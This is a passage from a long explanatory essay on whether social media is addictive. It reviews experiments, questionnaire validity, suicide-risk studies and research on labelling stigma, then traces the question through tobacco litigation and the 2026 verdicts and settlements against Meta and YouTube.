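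Their policy brief describes a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults, whom they recruited through Facebook advertisements. An app installed on participants' Android phones recorded time spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They then chose at random which people to offer two kinds of help.

The first was a bonus of $2.50 for every hour people cut from their use, paid for three weeks. It reduced use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, those who had received the bonus were still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group, a difference of 8%. This suggests habit formation, because the difference should have disappeared with the payments if past use had no effect on present use.

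The other was a tool for setting daily time limits on each app, which took effect the next day. Nobody paid people to use it, but 89% of those offered it set limits, and the whole group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, people were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks. Someone who is happy with their use, and expects to stay happy with it, has little reason to limit it in advance. Allcott and colleagues take these results as evidence that people knew they had a self-control problem.

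The researchers used both results to estimate an economic model of how people decide how long to spend on the apps. In the model, removing self-control problems cut use by 31%, or 48 minutes a day, which implies a drop from about 155 minutes to 107. Habit formation makes the effect of temptation larger. If temptation adds 30 minutes to someone's use every day, and each extra minute today leads to another 0.3 of a minute tomorrow, the extra use eventually settles at 30 ÷ (1 − 0.3), or about 43 minutes a day.

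The estimate of about one third is less certain than the experiment's results. The limits removed only 22 of the 48 minutes, and the rest comes from the model. The limits could plausibly have fallen short because some participants could override theirs immediately, and because people tended to underestimate their future use of the apps and so may have set their limits too high. But a different model could give a different figure.

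Self-control problems accounted for less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%, so the overall figure of a third of use does not show what share of users are addicted. The economic definition does not specify how many minutes make someone an addict, and does not require functional impairment. Participants reported similar trouble with exercise, diet and saving for retirement, and if every failure to follow through on a plan counted as an addiction, nearly everyone would be an addict.

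The bonus for cutting down raised an overall measure of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people could concentrate better. It had no statistically significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety. The reductions lasted only a few weeks, though, and a small average gain can include a large benefit to a few people.

The period and the sample limit how far these results apply today. Short videos have become far more popular since 2020, and the participants were 34 on average. The sample was not representative of American adults, although adjusting for this made the estimated effect of self-control problems larger. The researchers also guided people through setting their limits, whereas most phones have a similar tool hidden in a menu, and few people use it.

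These findings are compatible with those of Gunschera and colleagues. Allcott and colleagues suggest that temptation may fade quickly, so that people choose more sensibly for even a few minutes from now than for the present moment. In the TikTok and Netflix experiment, participants spent nearly half an hour making decisions about what they would do afterwards. If temptation is strongest when the next video is already playing, the task would have missed most of it. TikTok also takes almost no effort to open, so people could overuse it without being willing to work hard for it.

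The economic definition also distinguishes addictive features from merely engaging ones. Allcott and colleagues call a feature addictive if users would choose in advance not to have it, even though they use it in the moment. For example, a viewer might look forward all day to the next episode of a series but wish it would not start automatically at midnight. The writing and the autoplay both keep her watching, but only the autoplay is addictive in this sense.

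### Addicted to friends

Satchell, Fido and colleagues (2020) tested how easily addiction questionnaires could make something healthy look like an addiction. For their satirical study, *Development of an Offline-Friend Addiction Questionnaire (O-FAQ)*, they took the statements from four social media questionnaires, including the one that became the Bergen scale, and changed "Facebook" or "social media" to "spending time with friends". They asked 807 people, mostly in Britain, to rate 37 statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree").

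The new questionnaire did well on the usual checks. People gave similar answers four weeks later (correlations of .72 to .86), and higher scorers spent more time with their friends and took more risks with their health. The researchers then applied a version of the looser cut-off from the Facebook study by Andreassen and colleagues, counting anyone who gave a 3 ("neither agree nor disagree") or more to over half the statements as an addict. By this standard, 558 people (69%) were addicted to their friends, although people could qualify without agreeing with a single statement.

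The satire is a little unfair to the Bergen scale. A 3 on that scale means "sometimes", which is at least a report of a symptom. The original cut-off of four statements out of six would also equal about 25 out of 37 here, and the average participant gave a 3 or more to only 22. Under the stricter rule, which requires a 3 or more on every statement, just five people (0.62%) counted as addicts, but 37 out of 37 is much harder to reach than six out of six. So the study doesn't show how many people the Bergen scale wrongly labels. It does show that stable answers and plausible correlations are not enough to validate an addiction scale, because a questionnaire about friendship has them too.

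Twenty of the statements were about things like thinking about friends or craving their company, so a person could reach the cut-off of 19 on these alone, without any sign of harm. People rated these statements 3.34 on average, compared with 2.37 for the statements about disruption to work, sleep or family life.

Research on gaming has found a similar split. Bediou, Nguyen-Danse and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Dilemmas*, review evidence that three of the six components in Griffiths's model (salience, mood modification and tolerance) typically don't distinguish keen players from addicted ones. The other three (withdrawal, conflict and relapse) are more closely related to what psychologists call obsessive passion, in which people pursue an activity inflexibly and it damages the rest of their lives. A scale that gave more weight to these three would probably classify far fewer sociable people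 as addicts. Not every hobby looks like an addiction, however. Satchell and colleagues mention an earlier satirical study in which regular players of Star Wars card and miniature games did not qualify as addicts.

### Addictive use, hours and suicidal behaviour

A questionnaire can be a poor way to diagnose an addiction and still identify young people at risk. The best-known evidence comes from Xiao, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Addictive Screen Use Trajectories and Suicidal Behaviors, Suicidal Ideation, and Mental Health*. They followed 4,285 American children, whose average age was 10 at the start. In the second, third and fourth years, the children answered questions about addictive use of social media, phones and video games. One item was "I feel the need to use social media apps more and more." The researchers grouped children whose scores followed similar paths.

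Children whose scores for addictive social media use increased had 2.14 times the risk of suicidal behaviour of those whose scores stayed low (95% confidence interval 1.61 to 2.85). Those whose scores rose to a high peak had 2.39 times the risk (1.66 to 3.43). Total screen time at the start of the study did not predict suicidal behaviour or worse mental health.

The absolute risks were much lower than these ratios may suggest. According to Columbia University's press release on the study, *Addictive Use of Social Media, Not Total Time*, about 5% of the children showed suicidal behaviour in the fourth year, which included preparations as well as attempts. About 40% had high or increasing addictive use of social media. Together with the risk ratios, these figures imply a risk of roughly 3 or 4 in 100 for children with low addictive use and 7 or 8 in 100 for the rest. Although most children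 in both groups showed no suicidal behaviour that year, a doubling of such a serious risk still matters.

The comparison somewhat favoured addictive use over hours. The researchers used screen time from the start of the study, when the children were about 10, but addictive use from as late as the fourth year, the same year as the suicidal behaviour. A child who was already in despair that year might have scored higher on addictive use as a result. Some of the statements used to measure addictive use, such as one about playing video games to forget problems, are also close to direct measures of distress.

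Other explanations are possible. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at addictive screen use*, Amy Orben, also a senior author of the TikTok experiments, points out that poor self-control could cause both problems with technology and poor mental health. Lisa Henderson, a psychologist at the University of York, notes that the researchers did not directly test whether struggling children turn to screens, which might then make them feel worse.

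Two studies from 2026 dealt better with timing by measuring use first and suicidal thoughts or behaviour months later. *Prospective Associations Between Early Adolescent Problematic Screen Use, Mental Health, Sleep* (Nagata, Shim and colleagues) studied 8,119 children aged 11 and 12. Problematic use of social media, phones or video games predicted suicidal behaviour a year later, after adjustment for other factors measured at the start. The children came from the same national cohort as those in the earlier study, so this is not an independent replication. *When social media hurts* (Quintana-Orts, Yudes and colleagues) used separate data. According to Stavropoulou's summary in *Clinical research updates*, 517 pupils completed the Spanish version of the Bergen scale, and those with higher scores tended to report more suicidal thoughts nine months later. These results make it less likely that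 current distress alone explains the association, but neither study was an experiment, so they cannot establish that addictive use causes suicidal thoughts.

The number of hours spent on social media may matter as well. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* reports on 1,195 young people in Melbourne, surveyed every year from age 12 to 18 about their social media use. Using it for more than two hours a day, rather than less than one, was associated with about 6 extra cases of high depressive symptoms and about 5 extra cases of poor well-being per 100 people a year later. The estimated risks were greatest at ages 12 and 13. Addictive use still seems to be a better warning sign than hours alone.

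### What each definition allows one to say

There is no good evidence that TikTok is addictive in the neural sense, meaning that it causes the kind of wanting seen in drug addiction. A headline such as "How digital media turned us all into dopamine addicts", which Gunschera and colleagues quote from the *Guardian*, goes far beyond the evidence. But the experiments could rule out little, so it is also too early to conclude that TikTok cannot be addictive.

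The neural mechanism matters for treatment. J. John Mann, a psychiatrist and senior researcher on the study of American children, told Columbia University that partial access can quickly reinforce an addiction, but that nobody yet knows whether children need to give up screens completely or just cut down. Gunschera and colleagues warn that treatments built around abstinence may not work if problematic social media use has a different mechanism. Treatment trials could settle this sooner than more argument about the word "addiction".

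The economic definition supports the claim that many adults use social media more than they would choose to, and that self-control problems accounted for roughly a third of use among participants in the 2020 experiment. This is a good reason to offer people time limits that are easy to find and hard to override, but a doctor can't use the definition to determine which of them need treatment.

When addiction is defined by symptoms, a child's high score justifies asking her how she is sleeping, how school is going and whether she has thought about hurting herself, but not telling her parents that she has an addiction or that social media has made her suicidal. Estimates of how many people are affected need similar care. *Major Study Finds That the Internet, With All Its Intentionally Addictive Features* (Wilkins, 2026) reports a new estimate that over 10% of the world's population has problematic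 internet use. That category includes online gambling and compulsive spending, so the figure is not a rate of social media addiction.

The same person can also meet one definition of addiction but not another. A man who pays for an app to keep him off Instagram at night has a self-control problem, and an economist could reasonably call his use addictive, even though he might work no harder for Instagram than for a film. A clinician would want to know whether he had tried to stop and failed, and how the late nights had affected his job and marriage.

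## What does the word do to users, and whom does it blame?

Critics of the word "addiction" worry that someone who applies it to her late-night scrolling may feel ashamed, give up on stopping, and never ask why the app is so hard to put down. Researchers have tested for some of these effects in Instagram users, and a larger body of research examines how words such as "disease" affect attitudes to people with drug problems.

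### Feeling addicted and scoring as addicted

Ian Anderson of the California Institute of Technology and Wendy Wood of the University of Southern California published the main study in *Scientific Reports* in November 2025. According to the publisher's press release, Nature Asia's *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025), they first surveyed 380 American adults who used Instagram and whose average age was 44. Of these, 18% agreed at least somewhat that they were addicted to it, including 5% who substantially agreed. Only 2% had symptoms that suggested a risk of addiction.

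Techdirt's *The 'Social Media Addiction' Narrative May Be More Harmful Than Social Media*, which attacks the word "addiction", explains that Anderson and Wood measured symptoms with the Bergen scale. The most common symptom was thinking about Instagram a lot. About 4% of users were often or very often restless or troubled when they couldn't use it. Half of the frequent users recognised that they had Instagram habits.

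Two per cent of 380 is about eight people, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 4%. That is still far below 18%, but a lower cut-off might narrow the gap. A commenter on the Techdirt article who quotes from the paper gives the criterion as a score of 24, with no answer below the midpoint. If that is right, the criterion was much stricter than the cut-off of 19 that Bányai and colleagues chose, and the 2% depends heavily on it.

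The claim that people "overestimate" their addiction also holds only if they meant the word in its clinical sense. Someone who only means that she uses Instagram more than she would like may well be right, as the experiment by Allcott and colleagues suggests. Researchers would have to ask people which sense they meant.

Two Spanish psychologists commented on the study in Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its “addictive” nature* (2025). Natalia Martín-María thought the participants' age was its most important limitation and wanted the study repeated with people aged 12 to 30. Esther Rincón thought the paper was of high quality. But she pointed out that, without diagnostic criteria, researchers and clinicians have to rely on questionnaires, and that clinicians do see very serious cases, including children who are failing at school. Patients rarely come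 in saying that they are addicted to Instagram. More often they seek help for a problem such as anxiety or depression, and the digital problem emerges later. So the people who call themselves addicted may not be the ones with the most serious problems.

Anderson and Wood suspected that the news had taught people to describe heavy use as addiction. They counted American news articles from November 2021 to November 2024 and found 4,383 that mentioned "social media addiction" and 50 that mentioned "social media habit". Coverage peaked when lawsuits against Instagram's owner, Meta, were in the news. It was also heavy around May 2023, when the Surgeon General, the US government's leading spokesperson on public health, issued a warning about social media.

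This count shows which of the two phrases journalists prefer. But it misses articles that describe a habit in other words, such as "glued to their phones", and would include articles that mention "social media addiction" only to reject it, as Techdirt's does. It also can't show that reading the news makes people feel addicted. *Beyond time spent online*, a study of how people judge their own social media use against media stories and expert warnings, can't show this either, because it did not measure how many of these stories and warnings people had come across.

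### Two minutes of thinking about addiction

Anderson and Wood also ran an experiment with 824 adults, whom Nautilus' *You're Probably Not Addicted to Social Media* (2025) describes as daily Instagram users. They randomly assigned some participants to read language from the Surgeon General's warning, to the effect that frequent, excessive use is addictive, and to reflect on their own use as an addiction. The other group did neither. Both groups then answered questions about how much control they felt they had, whom they blamed for their overuse, and their past attempts to cut down.

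The people who had thought about addiction felt less in control and blamed both themselves and Instagram more. They also recalled more failed attempts to cut down and more strongly wanted to use Instagram less.

Anderson and Wood argue that the label can become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because people who think they are addicted expect to fail and so find it harder to change. The experiment supports the first step, the loss of confidence. It doesn't show that anyone went on to use Instagram more, because it measured only feelings and memories. Participants' stronger desire to cut down could even have reduced their use, if it led them to set a time limit or delete the app. Some may also have been too confident to begin with, like the participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment who underestimated their future use.

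The result for failed attempts is odd because Anderson and Wood assigned people at random, so both groups should have had about the same number of past failures. Two minutes of reflection can only have changed what people remembered or what they counted as a failure. This is good evidence that the label affects how people see their own history. It also casts doubt on a finding from the survey, in which people who felt addicted reported more failed attempts. Some of them may have had no more trouble stopping than anyone else, but remembered it differently.

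Anderson and Wood were impressed that such a brief exposure had a statistically significant effect, but people's confidence may not have fallen by much. If the two groups were equal in size, a difference of only about 0.14 standard deviations would have been significant. Anderson and Wood presume that years of news coverage have larger effects. That is possible, though people may also stop noticing a word they hear every day.

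A bigger problem is that the experiment didn't compare "addiction" with any other word. People who spend two minutes thinking about their excessive use, with the Surgeon General's warning in front of them, might feel less in control whether the text calls it an addiction, problematic use or a bad habit. In a passage that Techdirt quotes, Anderson and Wood cite earlier findings that just seeing an addiction questionnaire can make people feel worse. A third group who reflected on their "problematic use" would have helped show whether the American Academy of Pediatrics' preferred term does less damage.

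### Blame and hope in research on drug problems

Researchers have directly compared different words for drug problems. *A US national randomized study to guide how best to reduce stigma* (Kelly, Greene and Abry, 2021) gave 3,635 American adults a short description of Alex, who was being treated for an opioid problem. Different versions described Alex as a man or a woman and called the condition a "chronically relapsing brain disease", a "brain disease", a "disease", an "illness", a "disorder" or a "problem". Participants then answered 27 questions about matters such as how much Alex was to blame, how dangerous Alex was and how likely Alex was to recover.

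Readers blamed Alex least when the condition was called a "chronically relapsing brain disease". But they also thought Alex more dangerous and less likely to recover than did people who read "problem". The Recovery Research Institute's *Describing addiction as a “chronically relapsing brain disease”*, a bulletin from the researchers' own institute, reports that blame was highest for "problem" and "disease", and that all the differences were small.

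The word "problem" left people more hopeful but also more inclined to blame, which complicates the case for replacing "addiction" with "problematic use". But the comparison is loose, because "addiction" was not one of the six terms and people may judge someone who scrolls all night quite differently from someone who takes opioids.

In other research, biological explanations of mental disorders increased pessimism about recovery more consistently than they reduced blame. *Comparison of the Effects of a Genetic, a Mild Encephalitis*, a paper on schizophrenia, cites a review of 28 experiments in which these explanations did both. A separate meta-analysis, *Neuroscientific explanations and the stigma of mental disorder*, also found more pessimism, but no relationship with blame.

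Pennington, Monk and colleagues (2023), in *The Labels and Models Used to Describe Problematic Substance Use*, even found the reverse for blame. They gave each of 1,613 people one of eight descriptions, and those who read "chronically relapsing brain disease" assigned more blame than those who read "problem". The researchers call this "genetic" blame, so participants may have been attributing the condition to the person's genes rather than to bad behaviour.

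Most of these experiments asked people to judge somebody else. *How is acceptance of the brain disease model of addiction related to Australians’ attitudes* describes advocates' hope that the brain disease view will also help people with an addiction judge themselves less harshly. If drugs have changed a person's brain so that stopping is very hard, the person has less reason for self-blame and may be readier to seek treatment. But the Instagram users in Anderson and Wood's experiment felt less able to control their use and also blamed themselves more for it. Perhaps they took the warning about "excessive" use to mean that they had brought the addiction on themselves.

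Pickard (2017), in *Responsibility without Blame for Addiction*, draws on clinical practice to argue that others can acknowledge an addicted person's choice and agency without blaming them. A clinician who follows this advice would tell a patient that she can change and that nobody is condemning her. The Instagram users came away with nearly the opposite message, that they had little control and were to blame.

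Research on food may be a closer parallel than research on opioids, because nobody can give up eating and few people can give up their phones. *Food Addiction Beliefs Amongst the Lay Public* proposes that the label can trap people in a cycle. People who think they are food addicts try to avoid certain foods, the restriction strengthens their cravings, and they eventually overeat. They then take this as further proof that they are addicts. An Instagram user could similarly delete the app, miss it badly and reinstall it a week later. The cycle is still a hypothesis, and the paper also suggests that the label might ease people's guilt after they overeat.

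The evidence on how others see "food addicts" is mixed. In *Obesity Stigma*, an experiment with 438 participants, the label appeared to worsen attitudes toward a woman with obesity, perhaps most among people with few addiction-like eating habits. *Ethical, Stigma, and Policy Implications of Food Addiction*, a review, describes two studies with different results. In one, explaining obesity as food addiction reduced blame. In the other, the label "obese food addict" attracted more stigma than "obese" or "food addict" alone.

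A stigmatising label can also keep people who do have a serious problem from recognising it. *(Mis)understanding alcohol use disorder* reports that the term "alcoholic" was associated with lower problem recognition among people who were drinking at harmful levels. Some heavy social media users may likewise decide that they are not addicts and so have nothing to worry about. However, the Recovery Research Institute points out that members of Alcoholics Anonymous have long used terms that increase stigma among professionals and the public, but it does not conclude that they should stop. A word that people choose for themselves, in a group that helps them recover, may affect them differently from one they read in a headline.

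### Warning labels about addiction

Four American states have passed laws that require health warnings on social media, so the wording could soon matter to millions of people. Stanford University's *Warning labels could curb young people’s social media use* (2026) describes a trial by Anna Grummon and colleagues with 1,012 people aged 13 to 29, about half of them teenagers. Each participant saw 15 messages in random order, laid out as if on Instagram. Most were health warnings on topics such as addiction, sleep, body image, and depression and anxiety. One was the warning California's law requires. Participants also saw a suggestion to take a break, similar to one on TikTok, and a message about seatbelts for comparison.

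Participants rated how much each message discouraged them from wanting to use social media. They rated all the warnings as more discouraging than the seatbelt message, and those about depression, anxiety and overall mental health as the most discouraging. The addiction warning was the only health warning they did not rate as clearly more discouraging than the suggestion to take a break. On average, it scored only 0.07 higher than that suggestion, whereas the other health warnings scored 0.16 to 0.30 higher, according to HealthDay's *Social media warnings could discourage use among teens, young adults* (2026).

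The addiction warning did raise awareness of the harms of social media more than the suggestion to take a break did. So it seems to have informed people without doing much to discourage them from using social media. Grummon speculates that the mental health warnings worked best because young people can see those harms in their friends or themselves.

The weak result for addiction may mean that casual use has diluted the word. A teenager who calls a puzzle game addictive may shrug at a warning that Instagram is addictive. Or young people may mind being depressed more than being hooked on an app. Researchers could separate these explanations by testing two warnings that describe the same loss of control, using the word "addiction" in only one of them.

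The trial's young participants fill a gap that Anderson and Wood left. But it too measured what people thought of the messages, not what they did afterwards, and Grummon's team says the next step is to test whether warnings reduce use. Neither question was about control, so the researchers would not have noticed if the addiction warning made people feel less able to stop.

Other warnings might backfire too. The technosapiens newsletter essay *Should social media have a warning label?* raises the concern that a teenager who logs in to message a friend, and reads each time that social media is harming her mental health, might come to expect the harm and so bring it on. Leaving out the word "addiction" wouldn't prevent this. California's warning leaves it out, and participants rated that warning about as effective as the other health warnings.

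### Who gets the blame in news and fiction

The Norman Lear Center at the University of Southern California studied how news and entertainment in the United States, Britain and France assign responsibility for the harms of social media. USC Annenberg's *The harms of social media are largely blamed on individuals* summarises the results. Only six of the 76 television episodes and films in the study blamed technology companies. Most attributed the harm to personal weakness or difficult parenting, and only four suggested a systemic solution. In television news, terms such as "attention economy" and "surveillance capitalism" came up fewer than 50 times across the three countries. Print journalists were more critical. About two-thirds of their articles mentioned systemic causes such as algorithms or monopoly power, and they proposed regulation more often than any other solution.

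These figures warrant some caution. Luminate, which supported the study, has a clear view of its own, and its campaigns lead said the coverage "lets tech giants off the hook". Counting academic terms may also make television news look less critical than it is, because a presenter can criticise Instagram's feed without saying "surveillance capitalism".

The study also doesn't show that the word "addiction" is responsible, because the researchers did not compare stories that used the word with stories that didn't. A scriptwriter can blame a boy's distress on his inattentive father without mentioning addiction.

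Lundahl (2021), in *Media framing of social media addiction in the UK and the US*, found that journalists in both countries treated social media addiction as an individual, psychological problem. Over time they also looked beyond the user, becoming more concerned about how addictive the platforms were and about the lack of public policy. Politicians can use the word to blame companies too. In WBHM's *Mental health warnings on social media?*, Zack Stephenson, the main sponsor of Minnesota's warning law, said of the tobacco industry that "Addiction was their business model", and that the same was true of big technology companies.

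People who reject the word also disagree about who is responsible. In *What is tech addiction?*, Stoller (2026) quotes Nir Eyal, a technology investor and author who sees some of the concern about addiction as a "moral panic" and thinks it unreasonable to hold companies responsible for some people's immoderate use. Anderson and Wood also think most heavy users are not addicted, but they want companies to "amend their platforms" so that users can regain control.

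Most remedies for habits are still things the user has to do, such as turning off notifications, logging out after each visit or keeping the phone out of sight. Anderson and Wood's earlier essay, *No, you are not addicted to your digital device*, described students who used social media less after they moved their phone chargers farther away. This advice is useful and cheaper than treatment, but it requires nothing of the company. Calling overuse a habit can therefore leave the user with as much responsibility as calling it an addiction.

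### Does the word win support for regulation?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether calling social media addictive makes people more likely to support regulating it. Kelly and colleagues studied six drug terms, but did not test whether the terms changed support for any policy. Boston University's *Social media should include warnings about nicotine, vaping* describes a poll in which Americans favoured a Surgeon General's warning label on social media by 8 to 1. But the proposed label was about adolescent mental health, and the summary reports no comparison of different wordings.

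Some historical evidence suggests that a medical label can influence politicians. *Addiction and the Brain-Disease Fallacy* quotes Alan Leshner, a former director of the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, on how mental health advocates won research funding when they began to call schizophrenia a "brain disease" and showed brain scans to members of Congress. "It really worked," he said. But research on schizophrenia has no obvious opponents, whereas some of the world's richest companies would oppose a limit on autoplay.

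Researchers could test the word's effect directly by describing the same video feed as "addictive" to one group, "habit-forming" to a second and "designed to keep people watching" to a third, and then asking each group whether the government should restrict it.

The evidence so far only partly supports the claim that the word "addiction" places the fault in the user. People in Anderson and Wood's experiment did blame themselves more, which harms them, but they also blamed Instagram more. That contradicts the American Academy of Pediatrics' view that the word blames the child and not the design. People can blame one party more without blaming the other less, just as a smoker can regret ever having started and still be angry with the company that sold the cigarettes.

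Anderson and Wood's participants read that excessive use is addictive, which reflects on the product, and then thought about their own use as an addiction, which reflects on them. The first step may have raised blame of Instagram and the second self-blame, but the experiment did not test them separately. If that guess is right, telling a jury that an app is addictive may discourage its users less than calling them addicts in a headline.

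## What has the word done in American courts and statutes?

Lawyers who sue social media companies often compare them to cigarette makers. People also disputed whether smoking was an addiction. American health officials did not always call it one, and when they changed their minds, they weakened one of the tobacco industry's main defences.

### Smoking and free choice

In 1964 an expert committee advising the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men, but classed smoking as a "habituation" rather than an addiction. It relied on WHO's 1957 definitions, under which an addict felt a compulsion to take a drug, tended to increase the dose, usually depended on it physically, and harmed society as well as himself. Someone with a habituation felt only a desire for the drug and might depend on it psychologically, but not physically.

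In 1988 Surgeon General C. Everett Koop reversed the classification. He concluded that nicotine is the drug that makes cigarettes addictive, and that addiction to it works in much the same way as addiction to heroin or cocaine. Researchers had learned a lot about nicotine since 1964, but the test for addiction had also changed and no longer required that a drug harm society. Koop's main criteria were compulsive use, an effect on the mind, and a drug whose effects lead people to keep taking it.

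Cigarette companies had long told juries that smokers knew the risks and chose to take them. A 1980 memo from the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, passed on a law firm's warning: "We can't defend continued smoking as 'free choice' if the person was 'addicted.'" After 1988, a smoker's lawyer could answer the free-choice defence by citing the Surgeon General on addiction. This answer was stronger against the claim that smokers chose to continue than against the claim that they chose to start.

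The word "addiction" was not enough to win cases. A month after Koop's report, a New Jersey jury awarded $400,000 to the widower of a smoker, Rose Cipollone, but found her 80% responsible for her illness. An appeals court later threw out the award. The industry's biggest defeat came in 1998, when cigarette companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. The states had sued over the cost of treating sick smokers, so the companies could not argue that the plaintiffs had chosen to smoke. Company documents also hurt the industry. In 1963 the top lawyer at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson had written that nicotine was addictive, yet in 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they believed it was not.

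### The Los Angeles verdict

The first test case over social media addiction to go to trial concerned a young woman known in court as K.G.M., or Kaley. According to CPR's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (2026), she told the jury she began using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, and that as a child she was on social media "all day long". TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, leaving Meta and Google's YouTube as defendants.

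Her lawyers had to work around Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law that stops courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. The companies could have relied on that law if the lawyers had blamed particular videos, so they treated the apps as badly designed products and blamed features such as endless feeds. A carmaker must take reasonable care over its brakes and warn drivers of dangers they might not notice, and Kaley's lawyers argued that the makers of Instagram and YouTube had failed in similar duties. Thomson Reuters (2026) explains that the dispute was therefore about whether the companies had behaved reasonably, and whether their designs or events in Kaley's life had caused her injuries.

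Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) put seven questions about Meta to the jury, paraphrased here:

1. Was Meta negligent in how it designed or ran Instagram?
2. Was that negligence a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.?
3. Did Meta know, or should it have known, that Instagram was probably dangerous for minors who used it in a foreseeable way?
4. Did it know, or should it have known, that users would not realise this?
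5. Did it fail to give an adequate warning?
6. Would a reasonable company have given one?
7. Was the lack of a warning a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.?

None of the questions mentions addiction or any diagnosis. A juror who thought Kaley had never met the criteria for an addiction could still answer yes to all seven, for example by finding that endless feeds had deprived her of sleep for years and made her depressed. The design needed only to be a "substantial factor" in the harm, so a juror could answer yes even if other causes, such as trouble at home, mattered more.

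The idea of addiction probably still mattered to the jurors, since it explains why a child would keep using something that was hurting her. But the companies were less able than cigarette makers to argue that users chose freely, because few people would hold a six-year-old responsible for opening YouTube.

On 25 March 2026 the jury answered yes to every question for both companies. TPI Media Group reports that the jury ordered them to pay $3 million in compensation and that punitive damages could follow. According to Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed*, the total came to $6 million, with 70% of the liability assigned to Meta and 30% to Google. Lawyers use early trials like this one to judge what similar claims are worth, though the verdict does not bind other courts. About 1,600 such claims were pending in California. At $6 million each,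 they would cost $9.6 billion, but other plaintiffs may have weaker cases.

Meta and YouTube asked the judge for a new trial or a judgment in their favour despite the verdict. She could have found that the law did not allow the claim, but she turned them down on 9 June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that Meta appealed and that YouTube had also appealed by mid-July.

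### New Mexico's polluting factory

At almost the same time, a New Mexico jury found against Meta in a case brought by the state's attorney general. The jurors had to decide whether Meta had misled people about its platforms, and how many New Mexicans under 18 had used them because they hadn't been properly informed of the risks. They found 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million.

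Judge Bryan Biedscheid then held a second trial, without a jury, on whether Meta had created a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right of the general public. He issued his ruling on 6 August in New Mexico's First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). Meta had compared itself to a polluting factory, arguing that a court may order a factory to stop polluting but not to shut down. Biedscheid accepted the comparison but used it against Meta. He wrote that the platforms were the factory, the posts and advertisements were its product, and the pollution was psychological harm to children and their sexual exploitation.

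Much of the evidence came from Meta's own files:

- A presentation from May 2020 linked fewer notifications to fewer sessions and less time spent on Instagram. It also described teenagers as very vulnerable because the part of the brain that helps them limit themselves is immature.
- Witnesses described an internal report which showed that by 2018 Meta knew that features such as autoplay and endless scroll were "addictive-like".
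- A presentation from August 2022 put the share of teenage Instagram users who showed signs of problematic use at 18.3%. It also found that 7.4% used the app at hours when most people would be asleep.

The evidence that social media had caused a mental health crisis was weaker. Zachary Ward, an expert witness, estimated that one in ten New Mexican children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health concern they would not have had without social media. He used published research and a 2023 survey, adjusting for other factors the survey had recorded. But a survey from a single year can't easily show whether social media makes children unhappy or unhappy children turn to social media. The estimate also covers every platform, not only Meta's, and a 2024 survey found that more American teenagers used YouTube and TikTok daily than Instagram. Three experts for Meta testified that scientific studies had not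 definitively established causation. Biedscheid thought their approach too restrictive and preferred to weigh all the evidence together, including what clinicians and teachers had seen.

He also wrote that the evidence about autoplay, infinite scroll, like counts and push notifications held "regardless of whether it is labelled as an 'addiction' or 'problematic use'". Some of the worst harm he described had nothing to do with overuse. In a 2019 document, Meta's staff had found that 26% of the accounts Instagram recommended to "groomers" belonged to teenagers, and a teenager whom a predator finds this way may hardly use the app.

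Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment. The state's expert had proposed a 15-year programme, but Biedscheid limited it to five years and reduced the amount because other companies shared responsibility. He also ordered protections for teenagers' accounts and barred Meta from recommending those accounts to adults who are not already connected to them. The order also requires Meta to stop minors in New Mexico from having romantic or sexual conversations with chatbots.

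The judge found infinite scroll and autoplay harmful but did not order Meta to remove them. He reasoned that requiring only one company to change them would put it at an unreasonable disadvantage and might violate Section 230 or the First Amendment, so he left those features to lawmakers. The blog post *Meta Pays 567 Million Dollars* (rawveg, 2026) also quotes him declining to order changes to the design of Meta's algorithms. Tech Policy Press reports that Meta will appeal. The five-year period will stop running during an appeal if Meta posts a bond.

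### The states' trial and settlement

Twenty-nine states sued Meta together in federal court in 2023. Meta tried to halt the wider group of lawsuits that included their case, but on 10 August 2026 a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, said it had no power to hear the appeal yet. The judges explained that Section 230 can protect a company from liability but not from being sued, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*. About 2,400 suits could go ahead, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*.

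Opening statements in the states' trial followed on 18 August in Oakland, California. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went first, claiming that Meta had broken their consumer protection laws, and all 29 states accused it of illegally collecting data from children (Bansal, 2026, *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California*). The eight jurors only advised the judge. To win on these claims, the states had to show what Meta knew, what it told the public and what data it took. They did not have to prove that any child was addicted, although news reports called it a trial over addiction.

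The trial ended in a settlement after about a week, so no judge or jury decided whether the states were right. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, reports that Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle the claims of 47 states. Clausen and Fernandez (2026) give a slightly lower figure in *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B*. Either amount is about a month of Meta's 2025 revenue.

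Several of the proposed terms deal with overuse. Meta agreed to a "hard cap" on children's daily time, enforced pauses, no push notifications during weekday school hours, and limits on like counts. The cap could work better than the limits in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, which some participants could override immediately. Other terms, such as age checks and controls on harmful posts about eating disorders and self-harm, have little to do with addiction.

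### "Addictive feeds" without addicts

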